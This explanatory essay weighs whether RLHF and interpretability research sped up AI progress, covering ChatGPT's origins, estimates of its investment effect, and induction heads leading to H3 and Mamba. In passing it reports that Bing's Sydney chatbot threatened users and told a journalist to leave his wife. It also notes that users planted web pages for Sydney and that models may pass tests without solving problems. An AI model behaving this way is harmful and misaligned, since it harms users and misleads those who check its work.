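The best early comparisons found a moderate benefit. In 2023, Stanford's AlpacaFarm project compared several methods on the same small model. The supervised version won about 44% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, and PPO raised this to about 55%. A 2024 comparison led by the Allen Institute for AI found that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks, while better preference data improved some results by up to 8%.

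Meta's experience with Llama 2 in 2023 is stronger evidence for RLHF. Many of its researchers had expected to prefer supervised training, since a written example carries more information than a comparison. The team stopped after collecting 27,540 examples because the model's responses were often as good as those people wrote, and it shifted its effort to comparisons. The researchers later credited RLHF with much of the model's writing ability. A company without RLHF would have run into the same limit, though it could still have had people pick or edit the model's best responses.

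RLHF adds much less to a model's knowledge than to its usability. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that training after pretraining improved factuality and adherence to desired behaviour, but GPT-4's average exam score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning at first lowered scores on several standard language tests, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary pretraining. So if RLHF made anything available sooner, it was mainly a usable product rather than the underlying capability.

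Comparisons like these can also underrate supervised fine-tuning if the people running them implement it badly. In 2026, fixing two bugs in a popular open-source training library raised the average score of a supervised mathematics model from 48.3 to 54.0.

### Would a supervised ChatGPT have succeeded?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued with Christiano about this in early 2023. Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so it deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3, but the public had not noticed until OpenAI offered it through a free chat interface. He thought a chatbot trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

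Habryka was wrong about the underlying model, because GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT was built on, was much better than the original GPT-3 at both language and code. *Scale, schlep, and systems* likewise attributes the period's progress largely to scale and only partly to "schlep", the tedious work of turning models into usable systems.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, gave an answer between the two in a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that someone fine-tuning GPT-3.5 without reinforcement learning could have got "pretty close", but not with one round of training on human-written text. Because a model has trouble imitating text that it wouldn't naturally produce, people would have had to edit the model's outputs, train on the edited versions and repeat this several times, which he called non-trivial.

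Schulman also said the chat format itself improved training. Contractors had struggled to judge whether a model had completed a piece of text "in a nice or helpful way", but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should talk. A chatbot trained with supervised learning alone would have had that advantage too.

Habryka's better argument was that RLHF gave developers much finer control over what a model wouldn't say. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about bad answers that could reach the newspapers than about the average answer. The InstructGPT results give this argument little support. The supervised baseline was the least toxic of the models that Ouyang and colleagues tested, although perhaps partly because its responses were very short. But the contractors had put helpfulness first when they judged InstructGPT's training data, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT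 to refuse many more requests. LIMA answered only 80% of sensitive prompts safely, which suggests that a small supervised dataset would not have been enough to train those refusals.

A free chat window is also not enough by itself. In August 2022, Meta released a free chat window in the United States for BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot trained without reinforcement learning, and it never caught on. Its underlying model was also much weaker than GPT-3.5, so this failure is consistent with both men's accounts.

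### Whether Sydney was a fair test

Microsoft seemed to provide a better experiment in February 2023, when it gave testers a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users and told a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and fine-tuned the model on dialogues instead. Habryka concluded that the next best method after RLHF produced a chatbot like Sydney, and called the result "economically unviable".

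If Branwen's guess was right, Sydney is some evidence that leaving out RLHF is risky. But Sydney differed from ChatGPT in several other ways. It could search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. Another participant in the argument pointed out that it also repeated itself far more than text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, neither of which had gone through RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly.

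Microsoft later confirmed that the Sydney chatbot ran on GPT-4. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 also sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs", and those versions used the company's whole reinforcement learning process for following instructions. OpenAI then spent months improving GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Sydney may therefore show what happens when a company releases a powerful new model too early, whether or not it uses RLHF.

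The Bing chatbot also wasn't a commercial failure. Microsoft kept it running, relaxed the limits over the following weeks and announced in March that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. A ChatGPT trained with supervised learning that behaved like Sydney would have embarrassed OpenAI, but it might have attracted just as much attention.

### Whether Schulman's team would have built it anyway

Christiano also argued that Schulman would have developed RLHF, or something equally good, without the safety researchers. Schulman had helped invent PPO and, as Kara Manke of UC Berkeley reported, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. He told Patel that he and his team turned to language models after GPT-3. A reinforcement learning specialist who wants to improve a chatbot needs some kind of reward, and people's ratings are an obvious choice.

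Habryka objected that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if persuaded that it would speed up commercial AI. The premise is fair, since Schulman co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety problems with Christiano and Amodei in 2016, and left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to focus on making AI safe. But he kept leading this kind of work at OpenAI for more than a year after ChatGPT's success made its commercial value obvious. That fits better with Christiano's view that Schulman mainly wanted to build useful things.

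WebGPT, an earlier Schulman project from December 2021, also suggests that his team could have managed without reinforcement learning. The model answered questions by searching the web. The version trained with reinforcement learning beat the supervised version in 58% of comparisons. The supervised version improved more when it generated 64 answers and a reward model was used to pick the best one, which beat its single answers in 68% of comparisons. Generating 64 answers to every question is too expensive for a free chatbot, but OpenAI could have fine-tuned the model on the winning answers.

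OpenAI also had time to try alternatives. GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022, and Schulman's team spent most of the year on the chat assistant. They spent part of that time on a browsing feature that they later played down, and after GPT-4 finished training in August, people at OpenAI "forgot about chat for a little while". If OpenAI then rushed to launch ChatGPT because of rumours about Anthropic, it would probably have launched whatever assistant it had by then. Without reinforcement learning, ChatGPT might have been clumsier but no more than a few months later, if later at all.

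### Independent adoption and shared staff

Habryka also argued that RLHF wasn't overdetermined, because the only other capabilities-focused lab to adopt it before ChatGPT was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. But DeepMind had used it too. In March 2022, the same month as the InstructGPT paper, DeepMind published GopherCite, a model that supported its answers with quotations. In September it introduced Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow 23 rules as well as to give answers people liked.

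| System | Developer | Published | Use of human judgments | Staff from OpenAI's early RLHF work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | Supervised training and filtering | None prominent |
| GopherCite | DeepMind | March 2022 | Supervised training and reinforcement learning | Geoffrey Irving |
| Research assistant | Anthropic | April 2022 | Reinforcement learning | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and others |
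| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | Supervised training and reinforcement learning | Geoffrey Irving |

Three labs developed RLHF for language models within a few months of each other, but not independently. Irving had led OpenAI's work on it before he joined DeepMind, and Amodei and Brown were authors of the 2017 paper. Three of that paper's other authors worked at DeepMind, so DeepMind had known about the method from the start.

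The inference is weaker when labs have staff in common, because their successes may all have one cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three labs had a 30% chance of developing RLHF by the end of 2022. If their chances were independent, there was a 66% chance that at least one would succeed. If all three depended on the same few people having solved the main problems earlier, the chance that any would succeed was 30%. Without those people, there might have been no project at any of the three labs.

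LaMDA is the most independent case. Google paid people to rate its responses for qualities such as good sense and safety, and trained the model to predict those ratings. It then used the predictions to discard bad candidate responses, and fine-tuned the model on better dialogues. This method included most of RLHF but not the reinforcement learning, and Google had it by the time OpenAI announced InstructGPT. Schulman remembered LaMDA as good at chat but more suited to playing a character than to helping with code. Google's reluctance to release LaMDA probably mattered more than the lack of reinforcement learning.

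The dates therefore support a narrower conclusion than either man's. Independent work had produced supervised instruction-following and filtering by human ratings before InstructGPT, and these would probably have been enough for a popular chatbot once a company had a model like GPT-3.5 and was willing to release it. There is much less evidence that another group was about to add full reinforcement learning for language models. If the safety researchers had never worked on RLHF, full reinforcement learning might have come a year or more later, but a successful chatbot would probably have come only months later.

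### Human feedback in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change mostly through models whose developers publish their methods. Until 2023 the standard recipe was InstructGPT's three steps. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, using a reward model to pick the best of several responses, then supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, followed by DPO. The model did not learn from the reward model's scores as it wrote.

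The larger change was reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. For mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, and for code, it runs tests. This requires no human comparisons and no reward model that could be exploited, although a model may still find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. This method became central to training with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Several developers now train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then train a single model to match all of them.

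Human preferences still matter where no program can check the answer, as in writing, advice and tone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* also describes using them, along with measured correctness, to keep training the system that chooses which version of the model handles each request. But AI is taking over some of the judging even in open-ended tasks. The newsletter Interconnects describes growing interest in "rubrics", lists of criteria written for each prompt. A language model uses the rubric to grade the response, in place of a reward model trained on comparisons.

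RLHF must have helped prepare the way for today's reasoning models, since it gave engineers tools and years of practice, and it arguably showed that reinforcement learning works on large language models. But DeepSeek trained one reasoning model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without human demonstrations or preferences, though the pretraining text probably included some output from RLHF-trained chatbots. Later researchers improved on DeepSeek's algorithm partly by removing the penalty for drifting from the original model. If RLHF still affects how soon powerful AI will arrive, it probably does so more through the money and attention that ChatGPT attracted than through the technique itself.

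## How many weeks ChatGPT's release was worth

Few people have tried to convert the money and attention that ChatGPT attracted into time. The best public attempt is Habryka's 2023 argument with Christiano in the comments on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Both were guessing, but they gave enough numbers for anyone to redo the calculation.

### From $10 billion to weeks

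Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this "totally unreasonable" and asked how much investment there was in total. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent internally by companies such as Google and Microsoft. Counting all of that spending, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he would probably be happy to agree. Much of their disagreement had been about what counts as AI investment.

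If progress is proportional to investment, a year with 2% more money produces 2% more progress, or about one extra week (0.02 × 52 = 1.04), and a year with 5% more produces 2.6 extra weeks. But research usually has diminishing returns. If progress grows only with the square root of investment, 5% more money produces about 2.5% more progress, or 1.3 weeks. Christiano guessed that a single year of extra money was worth less than a week, so he was probably assuming diminishing returns like these.

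Habryka thought that the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI 3–5 times as much per dollar as average AI spending, because more of it would go directly into AGI research. His rough rule was that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. If AGI research received 10% of ordinary AI spending and 70% of the money ChatGPT attracted, an ordinary dollar would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of a research dollar. A ChatGPT dollar would be worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, nearly four times as much.

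| Extra investment for one year | Progress proportional to investment | Exponent of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5% | 1–2.6 weeks | 0.5–1.3 weeks |
| The same money, counted 3–5 times (6–25%) | 3–13 weeks | 1.5–6 weeks |

Habryka's final answer was 8–16 weeks, higher than most of these figures partly because he included a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between the big companies. A possibility like that can easily outweigh everything else in the calculation. For example, a 5% chance that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by two years adds about five weeks on its own. Christiano's final estimate, for all the effects of releasing ChatGPT, was 1–4 weeks.

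The multiplier also has the same effect as a smaller total. Counting $10 billion five times out of $200 billion gives the same share as counting it once out of $40 billion. Anyone who includes only AGI research in the total has already made Habryka's adjustment and shouldn't multiply again.

### Whether one product could explain $10 billion

Christiano's main objection was that many other factors could be given similar credit. He listed OpenAI's existence, the invention of the transformer, the release of GPT-3, Google's early decision not to scale up aggressively, and Microsoft's willingness to invest, among others. He argued that if each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the variation in AI investment to be explained.

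In reply, Habryka guessed that AI investment varies by about 50%, or $100–250 billion, from year to year, and that half of this variation depends on how well products do. That half is $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20% of it, which he thought was about right for the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano then corrected his own objection in Habryka's favour, pointing out that independent factors' variances add up, while their effect sizes don't. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, and independent factors each push it up or down by $10 billion. In units of a billion dollars, the total variance is 100² = 10,000 and each factor contributes 10² = 100, so there is room for 100 such factors. Adding up effect sizes would have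 left room for only ten. More factors fit because many of them cancel out in any one year.

By this estimate, Habryka's claim was more modest than he made it sound. If products account for a standard deviation of $50–125 billion, an effect of $10 billion explains 0.6–4% of the variance, or between (10/125)² and (10/50)².

The correction works only if the factors are independent. If they always moved together, ten factors of $10 billion would produce the whole $100 billion swing. Several items on Christiano's list depend on each other, since there would have been no GPT-3 without OpenAI, so the real number of such factors is somewhere between the numbers for the independent and fully correlated cases. Another participant added that but-for effects can sum to more than the total anyway. Christiano's objection therefore doesn't rule out $10 billion, but Habryka's budget gives the figure little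 support because he chose the percentages himself.

### What happened to the money

Nearly four years later, we can check these guesses against investment figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts money going into AI companies through private funding, share offerings, minority stakes and acquisitions. It leaves out large technology companies' internal spending, so the last column of the table gives the total capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2023) and later editions of the same annual review. Most of that spending now goes into data centres, but some goes into other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

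| Year | Corporate investment in AI | Capital spending of the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $253 billion | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $201 billion | $155 billion |
| 2024 | $253 billion | $251 billion |
| 2025 | $582 billion | $416 billion |

Habryka's total for 2023 holds up fairly well. The two figures for that year add up to $356 billion, and private funding was about $104 billion, close to his $100 billion for new organisations. But acquisitions mostly change who owns a company, and much of the capital spending in 2023 had little to do with AI. One commenter calculated that $50 billion at each of four big companies would pay for about 55,000 people per company, including their equipment. The commenter found that hard to believe and guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. Adding that to the private funding gives $154 billion, of which $10 billion is 6.5%, or 3.4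 weeks of proportional progress.

Both totals fell in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year on the market, so nobody can find the $10 billion by looking for a rise in them. ChatGPT may still have had an effect, because the totals might have fallen further without it.

The clearest increase was at Microsoft, where capital spending rose by 45% to $41.2 billion. This spending had been steady at 13–14% of revenue for years, then jumped by about four percentage points. Platformonomics used that jump to estimate that AI accounted for about $9 billion of extra spending. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft also invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. Either sum would roughly match Habryka's figure if ChatGPT had caused it. But the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that Microsoft was in advanced talks to invest more in OpenAI. GPT-4 had also finished training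 by then. The two sums also overlap, because OpenAI spent much of Microsoft's money on Microsoft's own computers.

Google reacted quickly, but at first mainly by redirecting staff. The Decoder cited a Bloomberg report that an internal "code red" required Google to add generative AI to all its biggest services within months. Google gave one team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz, and announced its Bard chatbot 68 days after ChatGPT's release.

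According to its accounts (Alphabet, 2024), Google's parent company did not sharply increase capital spending until the last quarter of 2023, when it spent $11.0 billion, up from $7.6 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's finance chief, Ruth Porat, linked that jump to AI in remarks quoted by S&P Global. Capital spending for the full year was $32.3 billion, barely above the $31.5 billion of 2022. Research and development spending rose by $5.9 billion, but the 2023 figure included $1.7 billion for layoffs and office closures. Amazon's cloud division cut its capital spending by 10% in 2023, and Meta reduced its spending too.

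ChatGPT's popularity turned out to be a poor guide to investment in the short run. Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half, which would make it $15 billion, after analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Orosz (2023) reported that it had 100 million weekly users by November, but corporate investment in AI fell by a fifth in the year it grew from nothing to that size. Habryka was still right that ChatGPT was an extraordinary product, and Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026) mentions a billion users.

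### How long the boom would have waited

The four companies spent $96 billion more in 2024 than in 2023, and $165 billion more in 2025 than in 2024. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that their spending could pass $700 billion in 2026. The $10 billion figure is far too low if ChatGPT set all this off and nothing else would have done so for years, but it may be too high if something else would have done so a few weeks later. During the argument, Christiano had proposed a better question, which was how many dollars ChatGPT moved and how far forward in time.

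Habryka thought ChatGPT was hard to replace, partly because 1.5 years had passed since GPT-3 and almost no other lab had built anything similar. The gap was actually two and a half years, from May 2020 to November 2022, which taken alone strengthens his point. But GPT-3 wasn't good enough to make a chatbot like ChatGPT, so the more relevant gap is between the end of GPT-3.5's training and ChatGPT's release. That gap was less than a year, which is much weaker evidence that rivals would have taken a long time to build something similar.

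Christiano expected that, without ChatGPT, the public would have noticed by GPT-4's release how good language models had become. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT, and Anthropic released Claude the same day. According to Fortune (2025), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in autumn 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He has an interest in making Google look close behind, and without ChatGPT the company would have felt less pressure to launch anything. Still, several releases could have drawn the public's attention in spring 2023. Analysts also differ on which release to measure the spending boom from. A chart in Stanford HAI's report starts from ChatGPT's, while Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* starts from GPT-4's.

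The cost of waiting can be calculated. Suppose research goes at a steady pace r₀ until the boom begins and then speeds up, and that without ChatGPT the same boom would have begun d weeks later. Those extra weeks aren't a complete loss, because research continues at the old pace in the meantime. A milestone that the actual history reaches when the pace is r therefore arrives later in the baseline by about

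d × (1 − r₀/r)

The table uses 2023 capital spending of $155 billion as the old level and $700 billion as the 2026 level. If progress is proportional to spending, r₀/r is 155/700, or 0.22. With an exponent of 0.5, r₀/r is the square root of that, or 0.47.

| Delay to the boom without ChatGPT | Progress proportional to spending | Exponent of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 3 months | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
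| 6 months | 20 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 12 months | 40 weeks | 28 weeks |

A delay of three months gives an answer close to Habryka's, without his multiplier or his small chance of a huge effect. But if the public had first noticed chatbots three months later, the rise in spending might have been delayed by less. Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up its building substantially, according to Platformonomics, and chips were scarce throughout 2023. With GPT-4 still arriving on schedule, companies could have made up some of the lost time before the large increases of 2024. A delay of one to three months seems most plausible, which makes ChatGPT's release worth roughly 2–10 weeks. It could be less if the baseline kept catching up afterwards.

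The result depends more on the length of the delay than on any other input. Increasing the delay from one month to twelve multiplies the result by 12. By comparison, Habryka's range for total investment changes his result by a factor of 2.5, his multiplier changes it by a factor of 3–5, and diminishing returns roughly halve it. Investment figures also provide the least evidence about the delay, because they cover only the boom that happened.

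### How much of this was due to RLHF

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which is at least 4–8 weeks by his estimate. Christiano gave RLHF much less credit. If it accounted for, say, a tenth of the 1–4 weeks he estimated for ChatGPT, it was worth one to three days. Their estimates for RLHF would then differ by a factor of 20 to 40. Their disagreement over RLHF's share accounts for a factor of five, and their different estimates for ChatGPT itself account for a factor of four to eight.

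| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | If ChatGPT was worth 2 weeks | If ChatGPT was worth 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 day | 1 week |
| 50% | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| 100% | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |

Percentages like these are only a shortcut, because removing RLHF changes more of history than removing ChatGPT. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude would still have come out in March 2023, trained with RLHF. If nobody had developed RLHF, those models would have lacked it too. In the worst case, no company would have dared to release a chatbot for a long time, and RLHF would have been worth more weeks than ChatGPT. The evidence that supervised training worked nearly as well makes this unlikely. If there was a 15% chance that the boom would have come six months later without RLHF, and otherwise no delay, RLHF was worth about 2–3 weeks.

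Christiano later added a footnote to his essay with a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. If 100 people had each sped up progress by 0.3% and their effects were additive, the total speedup would have been 30%.

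## Whether interpretability research improved AI capabilities

Interpretability research produces findings about models, whereas RLHF was a method OpenAI could put straight into a product. These findings speed up AI development only if somebody uses them to create a better architecture, a better training method or a quicker way to diagnose faults. Most of the argument about whether this has happened concerns one discovery at Anthropic and the architectures that followed it.

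### Induction heads

Transformers rely on an operation called attention. For each token, a component called an attention head scores how relevant every earlier token is and copies in information mainly from the tokens with high scores. A large model has thousands of heads.

In December 2021 Anthropic's researchers described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and, a page later, the word "Captain" again. A head in an early layer has already marked each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Okafor" is marked as preceded by "Captain". At the second "Captain", an induction head in a later layer attends to the token with that mark, "Okafor", and makes the model more likely to produce it next. This works even on random tokens that never appeared together in training.

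*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. In models with more than one layer, the heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning. The paper stressed that its evidence for large models was only correlational.

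*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the idea for somewhat larger models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters could predict artificial sequences no better than chance when their induction heads were disabled. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

Olsson and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering models would help people anticipate dangerous behaviour, including behaviour that appears abruptly during training, as induction heads do.

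### How H3 used the finding

Attention is expensive for long texts. Twice as many tokens require four times as many comparisons, and the model has to keep information about every earlier token in memory. A state space model instead carries a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with each token:

x(t) = A x(t−1) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + D u(t)

Here u(t) is the input at token t, x(t) is the state and y(t) is the output. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. In 2022 such models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

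To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave small models two tests. In the induction head task, a special marker appears twice in a string of tokens, and the model must recall which token followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees several pairs, such as a–2 and c–4, followed by one of the letters, and must give that letter's partner.

| Two-layer model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
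|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (GSS) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state space models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing tokens at different positions. They designed the H3 layer to have both:

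output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, and ⊙ multiplies them element by element. The "shift" state space model stores the most recent tokens, and multiplying its output by V keeps a value only if the right key came just before it. The "diagonal" model stores that value for the rest of the text, and multiplying by Q retrieves it when the key appears again. Together, the two parts do roughly what Anthropic's pair of heads does.

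The team then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. The table gives their perplexity, for which lower is better.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer, with attention in every layer, scored 20.6. A hybrid H3 model with 2.7 billion parameters also beat GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size, scoring 5.4 against 5.7 on another collection of text. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

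### Whether H3 needed induction heads

Anthropic's finding contributed to H3. Fu and colleagues cited Olsson and colleagues as their reason for thinking these two tasks mattered, and they built the layer to solve them.

It is less clear that the H3 team needed the interpretability research. Without attention layers, H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between GSS and the transformer. But the main models the team scaled up kept two attention layers, and in that form H3 beat GSS by only 0.2 points, or 1%. Presumably the two attention layers could handle recall themselves. Google researchers had published GSS, including a hybrid version, in June 2022, half a year before H3.

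The associative recall test also predates Anthropic's work, and Fu and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper. The induction head task did expose the weakness more clearly, since S4D scored 86% on associative recall and only 36% on the induction head task. But a harder version of associative recall would have exposed it too. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) tested GSS on associative recall with sequences of 30,000 tokens, and it got about 5% right.

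### From Hyena and Mamba to the models of 2026

Poli and colleagues introduced Hyena, an architecture that replaced H3's state space models with long convolutions, which combine earlier inputs using weights that depend on how far back each input is. They reported that Hyena matched a GPT-style model at 355 million parameters with 20% less training computation. Their detailed figures show an 18% saving with slightly worse perplexity (9.2 against 9.1), and almost no saving for a smaller model.

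The more useful result may have been that architectures which did better on the small artificial tasks also did better on real text. Researchers could therefore use the tasks to screen designs with little compute before training a full language model.

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) lets a state space model's parameters depend on the current token, so that the model can store relevant tokens and ignore the rest. Gu and Dao wrote that intuition from the induction head task and a copying task guided this change, and they based Mamba's basic block partly on H3's. A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. However, Gu and Dao also named two recurrent networks from 2016 and 2017 among the closest precedents for the mechanism, and both predate the discovery of induction heads. The three architectures are also not independent evidence that the finding was useful, because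 Tri Dao worked on all of them.

Mamba's 2024 successor, Mamba-2, is mathematically equivalent to a form of linear attention, according to PyTorch's overview of hybrid models. Other researchers had introduced linear attention, an approximation of attention that uses less compute, in 2020, before anyone had described induction heads.

Both lines are now used in large models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers and layers that do no sequence processing, with a few attention layers, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). The largest, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among the other models that have adopted linear attention or a close relative. Qwen's version, Gated DeltaNet, began as an attempt to improve Mamba-2, so it also descends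 partly from H3.

These hybrids save a lot of memory. Raschka points out in *hybrid attention* that Qwen uses three recurrent layers for each attention layer, so its store of earlier tokens is about a quarter of the size it would be with attention in every layer. The total benefit is harder to measure. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia's latest hybrid produces text 2.34 times as fast as a Qwen3.5 model of similar size. But Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid, so this comparison doesn't measure the advantage over an ordinary transformer.

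All of these models still use attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) says developers keep some attention layers because fixed-size summaries are bad at precise recall. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrids, linear attention helps to work out what to look for and ordinary attention looks it up. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading open-weight models and found that their designs vary but that retrieving individual earlier tokens still plays an important part. H3's designers used induction heads to make recall possible without attention. Four years later, developers mostly use attention for recall and use the layers that need less compute for other work.

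### Lawrence Chan's view of H3

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, presented H3 as the first real example of the danger that interpretability research could improve AI capabilities. In a comment on the post, the safety researcher Lawrence Chan argued that H3 should change few people's views. Researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, he wrote, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted with scaling. The post also described H3's type of architecture as unlikely to become the state of the art.

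The factual part of this claim now looks wrong. One descendant of H3 has 550 billion parameters, so the approach has persisted with scaling by any reasonable standard, and hybrids are common among the best open-weight models. The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether the very best models use layers like H3's.

Chan's conclusion has held up better, but for a different reason. The gain lasted, but most of it would probably have happened without the finding, because Google had a competitive hybrid before H3 and linear attention was developing separately.

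The size of the gain also limits how much time it could have saved. Suppose the computing power behind the largest models triples every year (an invented round figure), and that Hyena's 18% saving applied in full to frontier training. The saving would then equal about nine weeks of growth, so it could have brought any milestone forward by at most that long, or by a month if other researchers would have found an equal saving a month later. This estimate leaves out the benefit of generating text with less computing power, which has become more valuable now that reinforcement learning requires models to write enormous amounts of text during training. Even so, the work on induction heads is unlikely to have sped up frontier progress by more than a few weeks.

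### Attention sinks and outlier values

The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts thinks interpretability deserves much more credit (*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, 2025). Besides H3, he cites a 2013 study that used a new way of visualising networks to build a record-breaking image classifier, and research on attention sinks and outlier values in transformers.

Attention sinks arise because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. When no token is relevant to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere, and in many models most of it goes to the first token, whatever that is. Researchers at MIT and Meta described this in September 2023 while investigating why models broke down after discarding their oldest tokens to save memory. A Llama 2 model's perplexity rose to more than 5,000 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but was 5.4 when it kept the first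 four tokens and the latest 1,020.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, gives heads another way to attend to nothing. Each head has a learned number b, and its weight on token j is

e^(sⱼ) / (e^b + Σ e^(sₖ))

where sⱼ is the token's relevance score and the sum runs over all the tokens the head can see. If there are four tokens and all score 0, an ordinary head must give each of them 25%. With b = 4, each gets less than 2%.

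Here, analysis clearly led to a change that reached a major lab's model. But researchers at Qualcomm had proposed another way to let attention heads do nothing in June 2023, and in July an engineer's blog post had suggested a formula close to OpenAI's. The field would have had a similar fix by the end of 2023 without the team from MIT and Meta.

Outlier values make it harder to cut the cost of running a model. Engineers often store a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which allows only about 256 levels. If the values range from −60 to 60, the levels are almost 0.5 apart, so a typical value of 0.2 is rounded to zero. In August 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported that transformers above about 6.7 billion parameters consistently have extreme values in a few places. By keeping roughly 0.1% of the values at higher precision, they ran a 175-billion-parameter model in about half the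 usual memory without making it worse.

In other cases the improvement came before the explanation. Alibaba's Qwen team compared 30 ways of adding gates to attention, kept the one that worked best, and found that it also nearly eliminated attention sinks. The team found the improvement by ordinary trial and error and analyzed it well afterwards. Raschka (2026) notes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Arcee's Trinity has a similar gate.

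The teams at MIT, Meta, Qualcomm and Alibaba wanted models that ran faster, used less memory or handled longer texts. They were not motivated by safety and would presumably have done the same work if nobody had worried about AI catastrophe. Potts can count this work as interpretability because his definition includes free-form analysis of almost any kind. By that definition, interpretability has clearly improved AI, but safety researchers account for little of the improvement, roughly as one would expect from the headcount prior.

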